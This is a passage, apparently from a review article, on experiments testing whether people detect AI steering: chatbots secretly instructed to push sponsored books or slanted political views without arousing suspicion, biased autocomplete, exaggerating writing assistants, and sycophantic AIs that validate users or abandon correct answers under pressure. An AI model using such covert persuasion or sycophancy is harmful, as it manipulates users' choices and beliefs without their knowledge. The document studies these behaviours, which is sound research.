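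Another 10,017 people, who did not know that an AI had written any of the paragraphs, rated the paragraphs and their writers on 29 attributes. The AI-assisted paragraphs made writers seem more extreme in their political opinions (by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale), more confident (7.8 points) and more hopeful (9.1 points), but less angry (3.7 points). They also made writers seem better educated and richer.

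Röttger and colleagues also asked the writers to describe themselves on the same questions, and found that readers' impressions were less accurate when the writers had used AI. This suggests that these differences did not arise because the AI conveyed people's views better than their own paragraphs did.

The writers were well placed to notice this, since they knew their opinion and had just written it down. Yet they edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, mostly in small ways. They preferred it to their own in 63% of cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better. When asked in general, most of them did not want AI to make their political views seem more extreme.

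Some writers may have noticed the change and accepted it to get a clearer paragraph. Others probably had no way to notice it, because an average shift of 4.5 points is hard to spot in a single paragraph and can happen without any false sentence. Writers could compare the two texts, but they could not see the impression each would leave on strangers.

The team ran another experiment, with 669 different writers, to test whether a warning would help. Some had to acknowledge a pop-up message before they edited the paragraph and again before they chose between the two versions. One such message was that AI tends to make people's political opinions seem more extreme. The messages had no significant effect on how often writers edited or which version they preferred. Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance is unlikely to explain why people accept these paragraphs. That seems too strong, because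 a writer can know that AI often exaggerates and still not notice that a particular paragraph does. Fewer than 200 people saw each warning, so the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

In a third study, the team generated several versions of each paragraph and used other models to select the one that seemed closest to the writer's own position. This roughly halved the exaggeration, but writers preferred the AI's paragraph in only 49% of cases, down from 59%. The selected paragraphs also made writers seem less confident and clear than ordinary AI paragraphs did, and writers had liked seeming confident and clear.

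Readers have even less information, since they see only the finished text. In a game with real money, 802 readers could send part of 20 pence to a paragraph's author. They were told that the amount would triple and that the author could return some of it. On average, they sent 1.56 pence more to authors who had used AI. The difference was 0.58 pence for the paragraphs in which AI had changed readers' impressions least, and 2.49 pence for those in which it had changed them most. In a persuasion experiment with 7,996 readers, AI-assisted paragraphs were more persuasive than human ones only when the AI had changed impressions a lot.

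The distortion itself may not have created the trust, because AI changed people's impressions most when the writer's own paragraph was weak, and readers might have trusted any well-written replacement more. Either way, readers did not become more cautious when the distortion was larger.

### The cost of checking

Checking the source protected people fairly well in the video experiment, but watching the video is also how they would have answered the question without an assistant. A thorough check can therefore use up the time that the AI was supposed to save. It is worth making when:

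p × s × L > c

Here p is the chance that the answer is wrong, s is the chance that a check exposes the error, L is the harm that exposing it would prevent, and c is the effort a check takes. Catching one error takes an average effort of c / (p × s).

Suppose a check takes two minutes and exposes 86% of errors, the rate at which the control group answered correctly after watching the relevant part of a long video. If 10% of the assistant's answers are wrong, the user spends about 23 minutes on checks per error caught. If only 1% are wrong, that rises to nearly four hours, and few people would spend that long on questions about the Olympics.

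Møller and colleagues' accurate assistant was wrong about 3 to 16% of the time, depending on the round and the length of the videos. People who relied on it without watching the relevant part of a long video were right 85% of the time, almost as often as people in the control group who had watched it, and they saved time. The benefit was larger for people who would have skipped the video anyway, since people in the control group who hadn't watched were right only about half the time. On these figures, people who would skip the video do better with the assistant unless it is deceptive more than about half the time. This comparison is rough, because different kinds of people may skip a video when they have an assistant and when they don't. Still, it is usually reasonable to rely on an assistant that has been accurate.

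Users don't know p, so they have to estimate it from experience. Once they stop checking, they stop getting evidence of whether their estimate is still accurate. In the third round of the video experiment, p rose to about 90%. At that rate, a user would need less than three minutes of checking to catch an error, but users got no signal that the calculation had changed.

Occasional random checks can reveal a change as large as this one. A user who checks one answer in ten would catch an assistant that is wrong 90% of the time after about 13 answers, on average, but would need nearly 1,200 to catch one that is wrong only 1% of the time. An assistant that was wrong only about one company's products could go unnoticed for just as long, unless the user happened to check answers about those products.

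Some distortions also take more effort to check than others. A user may need only a few seconds of video to expose a false detail, and a link to the right moment would make that quicker. A shopper may have to read dozens of reviews to find out whether a summary left out a common complaint. A reader who wants to know whether an AI exaggerated someone's political opinion would have to ask the writer, who may have approved the paragraph without noticing the change.

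## Experiments that ask users whether an AI steered them

An AI can steer someone towards a particular book or political opinion without saying anything false, so checking a source helps less than it does with a false answer about a video. Researchers who study steering therefore let people choose something or form an opinion with an AI's help, then ask them whether the AI seemed biased. The answers are the most direct evidence on whether people notice steering, and comparing them with people's choices can show whether noticing helped them resist it.

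### A chatbot that promoted sponsored books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The system secretly selected a random fifth of the books shown to each person to be sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the others.

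One group used an ordinary search page, which placed two sponsored books at the top of every ten results. The other four groups told a chatbot what they wanted to read, and it showed them five books at a time, one of them sponsored:

- The first chatbot put the sponsored book first but described all five neutrally.
- The second had instructions to push the sponsored book hard and never admit it.
- The third also pushed hard, but participants knew in advance that it would promote some books, and those books carried a "Sponsored" label.
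- The fourth had instructions to push without arousing suspicion, for instance by keeping its descriptions similar in length.

Each chatbot ran on one of five models (Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3 235b), and the models did not differ significantly in how often people chose sponsored books. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed "any bias" in the recommendations. Those who said yes picked out the favoured books from a list of everything the system had recommended.

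| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Share of named books that were sponsored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% |
| Chatbot, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% |
| Chatbot, persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% |
| Chatbot, persuasion with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% |
| Chatbot, concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% |

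The last column covers only the people who reported bias, between 43 and 160 in each condition. Random guessing would give about 20%.

Replacing a search page with a neutral chatbot made no significant difference to people's choices, but a persuasive chatbot raised the share choosing a sponsored book by 34.4 percentage points over the neutral one. It must therefore have changed the choices of at least 34.4% of people, yet only 22.3% reported any bias. Even if the persuasive chatbot influenced everyone who reported bias, about 12% of participants changed their choice because of it and reported nothing. The true figure is probably higher, since some of those who noticed the bias may have resisted it.

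Most people did not notice the bias, but those who did were mostly right about which books it favoured. Salvi and colleagues also calculated a combined score, which counts people who reported no bias as zero. It was 17.9% for the persuasive chatbot. It would have risen to 22.3% if the people who noticed had named only sponsored books, and to about 80% if everyone had noticed and had named books as accurately as those who did. The 80% figure is optimistic, because the people who noticed were probably more attentive than the rest.

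The steering left plenty of signs that users could have noticed. The persuasive chatbot's descriptions of sponsored books were on average 67 words longer than its descriptions of other books and contained superlatives or emotional language far more often. Even the chatbot that was supposed to conceal its intent wrote 29 more words about sponsored books. Outright false claims were rare, so fact-checking would have caught little of the steering.

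The researchers did not ask people who answered "no" to guess which book the chatbot had favoured. Some of them might have guessed correctly, which would suggest that they had seen signs of bias but thought them too weak to report.

### No condition without promotion

Every condition included some promotion, so the experiment doesn't measure how often people report bias when there is none (the false-alarm rate). The closest substitute is the 10.7% of people who reported bias in the neutral chatbot. With that as the false-alarm rate, sensitivity (d') is about 0.5 for the persuasive chatbot, 0.2 for the concealed one and 1.0 for the one with labels. But the neutral chatbot also put sponsored books first, and the people who reported bias in it named sponsored books more often than chance, so a few had probably noticed the order. The true false-alarm rate may therefore be lower than 10.7%, and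 sensitivity somewhat higher than these figures.

Asking people which books the chatbot favoured partly makes up for this problem. On the yes-or-no question, they reported bias only slightly more often for the chatbot that concealed its persuasion than for the neutral one, and the difference was not statistically significant. But 68% of the books they named for the concealing chatbot were sponsored, compared with 37.6% for the neutral one. This showed that many of the people who reported concealed persuasion had noticed real steering.

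Satisfaction ratings gave no sign of whether the chatbot had steered people. They rated their overall experience at 4.16 on a scale from 1 to 5 with both the neutral and the persuasive chatbot. They were also about equally confident that the book they had chosen would suit them.

Participants may have been more alert than ordinary shoppers. The researchers recruited only people who had agreed to take part in studies involving deception. Before the task, participants rated how much they worried that AI "may influence my decisions more than I realize", which could have made them suspect AI influence.

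### The "Sponsored" label and changes of mind

The results for the labelled chatbot suggest that some people knew about the promotion but did not call it bias. The researchers had warned everyone in this group, and the labels were prominent, yet about 60% reported no bias. Some may have ignored the labels, and others may have thought that an openly labelled advertisement isn't biased. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people saw the labels but didn't take them into account when judging the chatbot's recommendations. Similarly, some people in the unlabelled conditions may have noticed that the chatbot was selling them a book but considered this normal for a shop.

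With the warning and labels, 55.5% of people chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% without them. This difference was not statistically significant, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 15 percentage points to a rise of 4. The two groups also took part in separate studies about three weeks apart, so something other than the warning and labels could have contributed to the difference.

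This result is compatible with noticing bias offering people full protection or none. The warning and labels increased the share of people who reported bias by 17.6 percentage points. If each of these additional people had chosen sponsored books only as often as users of the neutral chatbot, the overall share choosing a sponsored book would have fallen by only about 6 points (17.6% of 34.4), close to the observed fall of 5.7 points. The result does show that telling everyone about the promotion left most of its influence intact.

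Salvi and colleagues also tested whether people changed their minds after learning which books were sponsored. Participants chose between the book and a $1 bonus, then chose again after the sponsored books were revealed. With the persuasive chatbot, the share who kept the book fell from 37.6% to 32.4%. Of the roughly 152 people who had first kept it, 26 (17%) switched to the money, while five people switched the other way. With the search page, 10 of about 133 (8%) gave up the book. These figures include people whose book wasn't sponsored, who had less reason to reconsider, so they may understate how often people gave up a sponsored book.

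The group that had seen the labels knew about the promotion from the start, but they changed their minds about as much as the other groups that faced persuasion. One explanation Salvi and colleagues suggest is that the debriefing described the experiment as a study of AI manipulation, which gave people more information than the word "Sponsored" had.

They also argue that the persuasion produced real conviction, because people exposed to it were about as likely as others to prefer the book to the money. But this conviction can't have been very strong, since at least 61% of people in every group took one dollar instead of a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40. People might resist more, or examine the recommendations more closely, if they were spending their own money on something expensive.

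### Chatbots with a political slant

Unlike the book study, an earlier experiment on political opinions had a comparison group that faced no deliberate promotion. For *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) recruited 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, to talk to a chatbot running on GPT-3.5. The chatbot had hidden instructions to answer as a "radical left US Democrat", a "radical right US Republican" or a neutral citizen, without revealing its politics.

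Each participant discussed two little-known political topics with the chatbot, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. In a separate task, they played a mayor and divided spare funds between education, welfare, public safety and veterans, with the chatbot's advice. Democrats who used the conservative chatbot reduced education's share by 5.7 percentage points and increased the veterans' share by 5.5 points on average. Republicans who used the liberal one gave education 5.0 points more and public safety 6.6 points less.

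The chatbots also influenced opinions on the political topics, but not in every case. On the two topics that liberals usually support, even the neutral chatbot moved participants from both parties in a liberal direction, and the liberal chatbot had no detectable further effect.

After both tasks, participants rated whether the AI had seemed "biased in any way" on a four-point scale from "definitely no" to "definitely yes". Of those who used a slanted chatbot, 54% answered "likely yes" or "definitely yes". The counts in the paper imply that 17 of the 111 people with the neutral chatbot (15%) did too. Treating these percentages as detection and false-alarm rates gives a d' of about 1.1. People were therefore considerably better than chance at recognising a slanted chatbot, although nearly half of those who used one missed it.

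Fisher and colleagues found no sign that recognising the bias reduced its influence. They warn that the study may have had too few participants to detect such an effect, and that the comparison between people who noticed the bias and those who didn't was not randomised. Their analysis is also a problem because they scored liberal shifts in opinion as negative and conservative shifts as positive, then estimated a single effect of recognising bias across both slanted chatbots.

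If recognising bias halved a chatbot's influence, people who recognised it would shift less to the right with the conservative chatbot and less to the left with the liberal one. In a single estimate for both chatbots, these differences would largely cancel out, so the analysis could miss real protection. This matters less for the two topics on which only the conservative chatbot had an effect, and recognising bias made no significant difference there either. The study doesn't show that people who recognised the bias were protected, but it is only weak evidence that they weren't. The same problem affects its more hopeful suggestion that people who know more about AI are less easily influenced.

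The slant was hard to identify from any single sentence. Fisher and colleagues analysed the budget conversations and found that the three chatbots used similar persuasion techniques but emphasised different considerations. The conservative one, for example, talked more about security. In one of the topic discussions, a Republican was inclined to support zoning for apartment buildings, but the conservative chatbot kept raising objections such as traffic and property values. The participant thanked it for making "some great points" and ended up opposed. The objections were reasonable, but the chatbot never gave the case for the zoning the same attention.

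### Autocomplete that argues for one side

Steering may be even harder to notice when the AI's words become part of the user's own text. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that tested this with 2,582 people. They followed an earlier experiment on opinionated writing assistants by some of the same researchers, described in AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023).

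In the first of the new experiments, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education. Some had an autocomplete tool that suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing, which they could accept by pressing a key. Others wrote unaided, or read a list of the AI's arguments before they started writing. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that people who used the tool ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those who wrote unaided. The list had a smaller effect, so the arguments alone don't explain the shift.

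The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of the suggestions. These users may have differed from the rest, but the result suggests that an AI's text can influence people even when they reject it.

The second experiment recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who received biased suggestions moved from their earlier positions towards the AI's, while the control group did not move.

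Few participants seemed aware that the AI had influenced them. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of those who had AI help called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Dolan reports that most participants completely disagreed that the assistant had influenced their thinking or arguments.

These answers are hard to interpret because participants gave them after writing, when their opinions might already have moved closer to the AI's, and people tend to find arguments balanced when they agree with them. In the first experiment, no comparison group used an unbiased assistant, so we can't tell how many people would have called an unbiased assistant's suggestions unbalanced. Some of those who denied being influenced may also have been right, since an average shift of half a point doesn't mean everyone's opinion moved.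 The second experiment could help identify them, because the researchers could compare each person's denial with how much that person's opinion had changed.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues expected people who knew about the bias to resist the suggestions. In their second experiment, they warned some participants before the writing task and told others immediately afterwards, but neither approach reduced the shift in attitudes. Röttger and colleagues' pop-up messages about AI exaggerating political opinions were similarly ineffective. Williams-Ceci's team wonders whether a warning beside each biased suggestion would work better.

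### Earlier experiments on faces and emotions

Earlier studies tested simpler forms of influence, in which an algorithm gave a judgement without arguing for it. In one task in Glickman and Sharot's *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people looked at sets of 12 faces and decided whether the faces were on the whole more happy or more sad. They then saw a biased algorithm's judgement and could change their answer. They changed it on 32.7% of trials when the algorithm disagreed with them, and on only 0.3% when it agreed. Using the algorithm also made people's own judgements more biased.

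Across their perceptual and social tasks, Glickman and Sharot found that people underestimated how much a biased algorithm influenced them, even though they had seen the algorithm's answer and deliberately changed their own. Someone can remember accepting a few corrections without realising that they have also begun to judge faces differently.

In *Unconscious Other's Impression Changer* (2022), people watched videos of others alongside an AI system's estimates of the emotions of those on screen. Estimates that were more positive or negative than usual shifted viewers' impressions in the same direction, overriding their own judgement. The paper describes the change as quick and unconscious. But the shift alone doesn't show that viewers were unaware of it, because they might have knowingly trusted the system's reading of a face over their own.

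Newer experiments mostly use conversations and writing assistants, where an AI can give reasons, respond to objections and adapt to the user. This makes them more relevant to current AI products, but it also makes it harder to measure whether users notice being steered, because a good argument can influence a user without misleading them.

### Why the detection rates differ so much

The three main studies produced very different rates of reported bias:

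| Study | What participants judged | Exposure before the question | Reported bias | Reported bias in the nearest comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues, persuasive chatbot | Whether they noticed "any bias" (yes or no) | One shopping task | 22% | 11% (neutral descriptions, sponsored books first) |
| Fisher and colleagues | Whether the AI seemed "biased in any way" (four options) | Two political topics and a budget | 54% | 15% (neutral chatbot) |
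| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Whether the suggestions were "reasonable and balanced" | One essay | At most about 25% | No group with a balanced assistant |

The 25% in the last study is everyone who did not call the suggestions reasonable and balanced. Some of them may have had no opinion or disliked the suggestions for another reason.

Question wording explains part of the difference. Fisher and colleagues let people answer "likely yes", which is easier to choose than a plain "yes". But this probably explains only a small part, because the false-alarm rates of the two chatbot studies are fairly similar. If 15% of the book buyers with the neutral chatbot had reported bias, as in Fisher's study, then at a d' of 0.5 about 29% of those with the persuasive chatbot would have reported it, still far below 54%.

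The word "bias" also means different things in different settings. A political chatbot that favours one side is clearly biased, but a shop assistant who strongly recommends one novel may just seem enthusiastic, particularly if the novel matches what the customer asked for. Many more users might have said yes if asked "Was the assistant trying to sell you a particular book?"

How strongly the chatbot pushes and how many chances people have to notice probably matter more. In Fisher's experiment, participants had three conversations with a chatbot that always favoured the same side and was instructed to express radical views. In the book experiment, the session ended when someone clicked on a book, so a participant could see as few as five. Instructing its chatbot to avoid suspicion reduced reports of bias from 22.3% to 14.6%, but it also reduced the chatbot's advantage over the neutral one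 in getting people to choose a sponsored book, from 34.4 to 13.8 percentage points.

Participants in all three studies were asked about bias only after making their choice or writing their essay. They might have noticed something earlier and forgotten it, or first thought of bias when they read the question. Asking during the task would reduce forgetting but make people more suspicious for the rest of the task. Each participant also received the AI's help in only one session, so these experiments can't show whether people would notice steering over many weeks.

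### Why noticing often fails to protect people

A person can realise that an AI is biased and still not know what an unbiased one would have said. Someone who suspects a conservative slant in advice on a city budget has no obvious way to decide whether to correct for it by two percentage points or ten. They could ignore the advice, but they would lose whatever was useful in it.

Users may also correct for the wrong thing. Salvi and colleagues found that the persuasive chatbots often added caveats to their descriptions of books that weren't sponsored, or described them in a few flat words. The more a chatbot did this, the more likely people were to choose a sponsored book. The chatbot's enthusiasm for the sponsored book did not predict their choices, perhaps because it was almost always present. This evidence is correlational, because the experiment didn't control which tactics the models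 used. But it suggests that a shopper could discount the praise and still choose the sponsored book, because the other four had been made to sound less interesting.

With autocomplete, the influence may come partly from what people themselves write. Williams-Ceci suggests three possible explanations:

- People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, to avoid feeling inconsistent.
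- They may infer their opinions from their own essays.
- Writing about one side may bring its arguments to mind more easily.

In each case, a warning about the AI comes too late or addresses the wrong thing, because by the end the arguments feel like the person's own. Similarly, Johansson's participants confidently explained why they had chosen a photograph that they had rejected.

Sometimes people have no good reason to resist. The sponsored books were picked at random from those that matched the person's request, so a reader who noticed the promotion could still reasonably want one. A chatbot with a political slant can also make a sound argument, and someone who recognises the slant, considers the argument and changes their mind has not necessarily failed to protect themselves. These experiments measure how much people's opinions and choices shifted, but not whether they would have made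 the same choice after hearing the other side argued equally well.

Comparing people who noticed with people who didn't may also understate how much noticing protects people. A chatbot that pushes harder is both easier to notice and more persuasive, so the people who noticed may have faced more pressure. They could have been swayed just as much as the others even if noticing helped them resist. To test this properly, researchers would have to vary whether people notice while keeping the pressure the same.

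Some experiments have come closer to this by telling people about an AI's flaws, with better results than the autocomplete warnings. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias in classification tasks, but in one of the three experiments they still followed the AI's wrong suggestions while it was helping them. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. However, ChatGPT was meant to correct their misconceptions, so people who resisted its arguments were more likely to keep them.

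## Experiments on whether users recognise a sycophantic AI

People who use a politically slanted chatbot will sometimes disagree with it, which may make them wonder whether it is fair. A sycophantic AI doesn't trigger this doubt, because its answers match what its users already believe.

Users can easily see when an AI agrees with them, but an honest AI also agrees with people when they are right. It is much harder to tell when the agreement is unwarranted, because that takes some idea of what the evidence supports.

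A user who expects to be right on 80% of the things they discuss with a chatbot should expect an accurate chatbot to agree with them 80% of the time and a completely sycophantic one to agree every time. If they start out thinking the chatbot is equally likely to be either, ten agreements in a row should make them about 90% sure that it is sycophantic. A user who expects to be right 95% of the time should be only about 63% sure, because they would expect even an accurate chatbot to agree with them nearly always. Repeated agreement therefore gives people who overrate their own judgement less reason to suspect sycophancy.

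### Advice about a quarrel

People who ask chatbots for advice about a quarrel can't look up who was in the wrong. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested how 11 AI models handle such questions. They used Reddit posts in which people had asked whether they were in the wrong and readers had decided that they were. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

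They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from Reddit. In one, a man tells his family at Christmas that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. Participants read a reply that told them either that they were in the right or that they were in the wrong.

In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The AI had instructions to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable in some conversations, and as unreasonable and morally unacceptable in the rest. The sycophantic version took the user's side about as often as ordinary commercial models did.

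The table shows the difference between people who got the sycophantic AI and people who got the critical one, on scales from 1 to 7:

| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with a supposed human or AI adviser | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict | +1.04 | −0.49 |

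Repairing the relationship meant apologising, trying to make things better or changing one's own behaviour. In the imagined disputes, participants also wrote a message to the other person, and 75% of those given the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those given the sycophantic one. Even so, participants rated the sycophantic AI's answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

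These results show that sycophancy influences people, but not whether they recognise it. The closest evidence on recognition comes from an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which analysed what participants wrote when asked for their impressions of the AI. About 7% of those who used the sycophantic AI called it objective, fair or unbiased, as did 8% of those who used the critical one. The difference was not statistically significant.

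As Cheng and colleagues point out, the percentages include only participants who mentioned objectivity unprompted, and more than 90% did not. Some of the others may have noticed the flattery but written about something else. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* therefore overstates the result when it says participants rated both AIs equally objective and could not tell which they had spoken to.

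The critical AI wasn't objective either, because it had instructions to find the user in the wrong regardless of what had happened. The 8% who praised its fairness were therefore as mistaken as the 7% who praised the sycophantic AI's. The comparison can't show whether people can distinguish a sycophantic AI from a fair one, because no participant talked to a fair one.

The lack of a neutral AI also makes the effects on conviction harder to interpret. The sycophantic AI may have raised people's belief that they were right, but the critical AI may also have lowered it. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one in 1,099 people. After a single conversation about a conflict, the sycophantic AI had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective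 less. This study measured different outcomes from those Cheng's team measured, but its result suggests that criticism may account for part of the difference in conviction. However, Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral answers as approval, so a neutral AI may not be a clean comparison.

Their second experiment also tested whether knowing that an adviser is an AI helps. Participants trusted a reply less and rated it lower when they believed an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. The influence was stronger on people who considered the adviser objective. This could mean that believing AI is objective makes people vulnerable, or that people who accepted the verdict then concluded that the adviser was objective.

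United Nations University quotes Dan Jurafsky, the paper's senior author, as saying that users know models flatter them but don't know that the flattery makes them "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic". That is plausible, but the experiments did not ask people how much they thought the AI had influenced them.

### Agreement looks unbiased

People's judgements of bias seem to depend heavily on whether an AI takes their side. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed political topics with either sycophantic chatbots, which validated their views, or disagreeable ones, which challenged them. People preferred the sycophantic chatbots and saw them as unbiased, but saw the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Talking to the sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme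 and more certain, while talking to the disagreeable ones made them less so.

Rathje's team calls this "blindness to sycophantic AI", but people may have noticed that the chatbot agreed with them. Someone who believes their political opinion is correct will naturally think an AI that shares it is being accurate. If they made a mistake, it was in judging whether the evidence justified the agreement.

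In their steering experiments, Fisher and colleagues found that 54% of people who used a politically slanted chatbot recognised its bias. That figure combines people who shared the chatbot's politics with people who opposed them. If the pattern that Rathje's team found applies here too, recognition would be well below 54% among people who agreed with the chatbot, the group most like users of a sycophantic AI.

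Rathje and colleagues also found that people enjoyed the sycophantic chatbots because of the validation, but that their attitudes became more extreme because the chatbots presented facts from only one side. A user who learned to ignore compliments would therefore still be exposed to the one-sided facts that change opinions.

### What users do notice

Experimenters often ask participants about the treatment to confirm that it came across as intended. In studies of sycophancy, these questions, called manipulation checks, show what users can perceive.

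In Ibrahim and colleagues' main study, people discussed personal matters with an AI every other day for three weeks. The AI affirmed their views, remained neutral or challenged them, and all three versions had the same instructions on tone and style. At the end, participants rated how much the AI had validated and challenged them, and their ratings matched how each version was meant to come across. People can therefore tell that an AI is validating them, at least after several conversations.

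A shorter study by the same team suggests what users miss. After discussing a personal situation with either a sycophantic or a neutral AI, 391 people rated the kinds of support it had given them. The sycophantic AI scored 0.73 standard deviations higher for esteem (recognising the user's strengths and validating them). At that gap, a randomly chosen user of the sycophantic AI would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen user of the neutral one about 70% of the time.

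Users' ratings of the two AIs for information, which covered practical advice and new perspectives, differed by only 0.07 standard deviations, and the difference was not statistically significant. Yet the neutral AI was instructed to present several perspectives, and the sycophantic AI was instructed to support the user's own. If users had noticed the missing perspectives, they should have rated the sycophantic AI lower on information, unless they thought its practical advice was better.

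People may recognise sycophancy better when they can compare AIs. In another of the team's studies, 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI without labels, then chose one to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one, mainly because they felt it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. So some people see disagreement as a sign of objectivity, although the challenging AI had instructions to question users' views whether or not those views were right.

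In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) studied detection more directly. They had 24 students with little machine learning experience fix two faulty programs, each with a different chatbot. One chatbot validated the students' misconceptions and the other corrected them. The students did worse with the sycophantic chatbot and spent more time following unhelpful advice.

The researchers then asked the students whether they had noticed any differences between the two chatbots. Seven described something related to sycophancy, such as one chatbot being more agreeable or offering fewer alternatives. Five mentioned other differences, such as formatting, and twelve had noticed none. The paper's headline figure of 71% who did not notice the sycophancy combines the last two groups. No student used the same chatbot for both tasks, so the study can't show how many people would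 report a difference that wasn't there.

Some students noticed that the sessions had gone differently but blamed themselves. One thought the sycophantic chatbot had offered no alternatives because they hadn't asked it open-ended questions. This mistake is easy to make because a sycophantic answer does depend on what the user says. Similarly, participants in Stille and colleagues' study corrected altered answers but assumed they had written them down wrong.

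Another student noticed that one chatbot was more agreeable but said they couldn't tell whether either had given them wrong information.

### Accuracy under pressure and users' approval

If users could sense when an AI was unreliable, they might rate it lower even without being able to say what was wrong. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, two had instructions to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and the baseline had no special instructions. Naveed and Fain first tested the versions without human participants:

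| Version | Accuracy on neutral questions | Accuracy after repeated challenges | Sided with both parties in the same quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | 19.4% |
| Baseline | 54.3% | 59.6% | 24.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | 40.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | 62.7% |

The first two columns come from different sets of questions, so they aren't comparable. The first shows that the instructions barely affected what the model knew. In the second, a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, and the strongly sycophantic version nearly always ended up giving one.

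Next, 200 people each discussed three policy proposals, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. They rated the objective version lower for respect and satisfaction than all the others, and lower for trust than the baseline. On five-point scales, the objective version averaged 3.66 for respect, against 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. It averaged 3.76 for satisfaction, against 4.41 for the baseline, and 3.73 for trust, against 4.26 for the baseline. The two sycophantic versions did not differ significantly from the baseline on any of these measures.

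So one could not tell from the ratings which version failed most often under pressure. But the proposals people discussed had no correct answer, and the accuracy figures came from separate tests. People never saw any version give up a correct answer, so the ratings don't show that they would knowingly choose wrong ones. The objective version also had instructions to skip unnecessary praise and push back directly, so people may have disliked its manner more than its disagreement. The questionnaire included questions about whether the AI had been respectful and had considered several perspectives fairly, but not about whether it had agreed too readily.

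The objective version seemed to make some people less sure of themselves. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with it, compared with 3.6% with the baseline, but the overall difference between the four versions was not quite statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. People changed their opinions at about the same rate with every version.

The last column of the table suggests that users could test an AI themselves by describing the same quarrel from the other person's side and seeing whether its verdict changes. If we treat siding with both parties as a sign of sycophancy, a single test distinguishes the strongly sycophantic version from the objective one with a d' of about 1.2, but the baseline from the objective version with a d' of only about 0.2. One test could therefore help users detect extreme sycophancy, but it would be of little use for judging an ordinary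 chatbot.

### Why fitting examples mislead a rational user

It might seem that only vain or careless people would fall for sycophancy. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show that it can also mislead someone who reasons perfectly from what they see. Their model has four steps:

1. The user sees some initial evidence, d₀, and assigns each hypothesis h a probability, p(h|d₀).
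2. The user picks one hypothesis, h*, and tells the AI about it. The more probable a hypothesis seems, the more likely the user is to pick it.
3. The AI provides a new example, d₁. An unbiased AI draws it from the true process, but a sycophantic one draws it from p(d|h*), the examples one would expect if the user were right.
4. The user assumes that the example is a fair sample and updates their beliefs with Bayes' rule, p(h|d₀,d₁) ∝ p(d₁|h) p(h|d₀).

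A hypothetical manager suspects that new scheduling software is slowing her team down. If she is right, 80% of projects should run late, and if the software makes no difference, 40% should. The software actually makes no difference, but she considers the two possibilities equally likely and asks an AI with access to the project records for examples.

Each late project doubles the odds that the software is to blame, because late projects are twice as likely under that hypothesis (80% against 40%). Each punctual project divides the odds by three (20% against 60%). An unbiased AI would typically give her two late projects out of five, while a sycophantic one would give her four. Her belief that the software is to blame would then change as follows:

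| Examples seen | Unbiased AI | Sycophantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 13% | 84% |
| 10 | 2% | 97% |

Every example could be a real project, so checking them against the records would reveal nothing false. The manager's only mistake is assuming that the AI chose them fairly. If she knew that it would find four late projects out of five whatever the truth was, she should stay at 50%, because the examples would be equally likely under both hypotheses. To be safe, she would have to give them no weight, since discounting the AI's enthusiasm would not be enough.

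Batista and Griffiths also prove that sycophantic examples leave the average belief of a group of such users unchanged:

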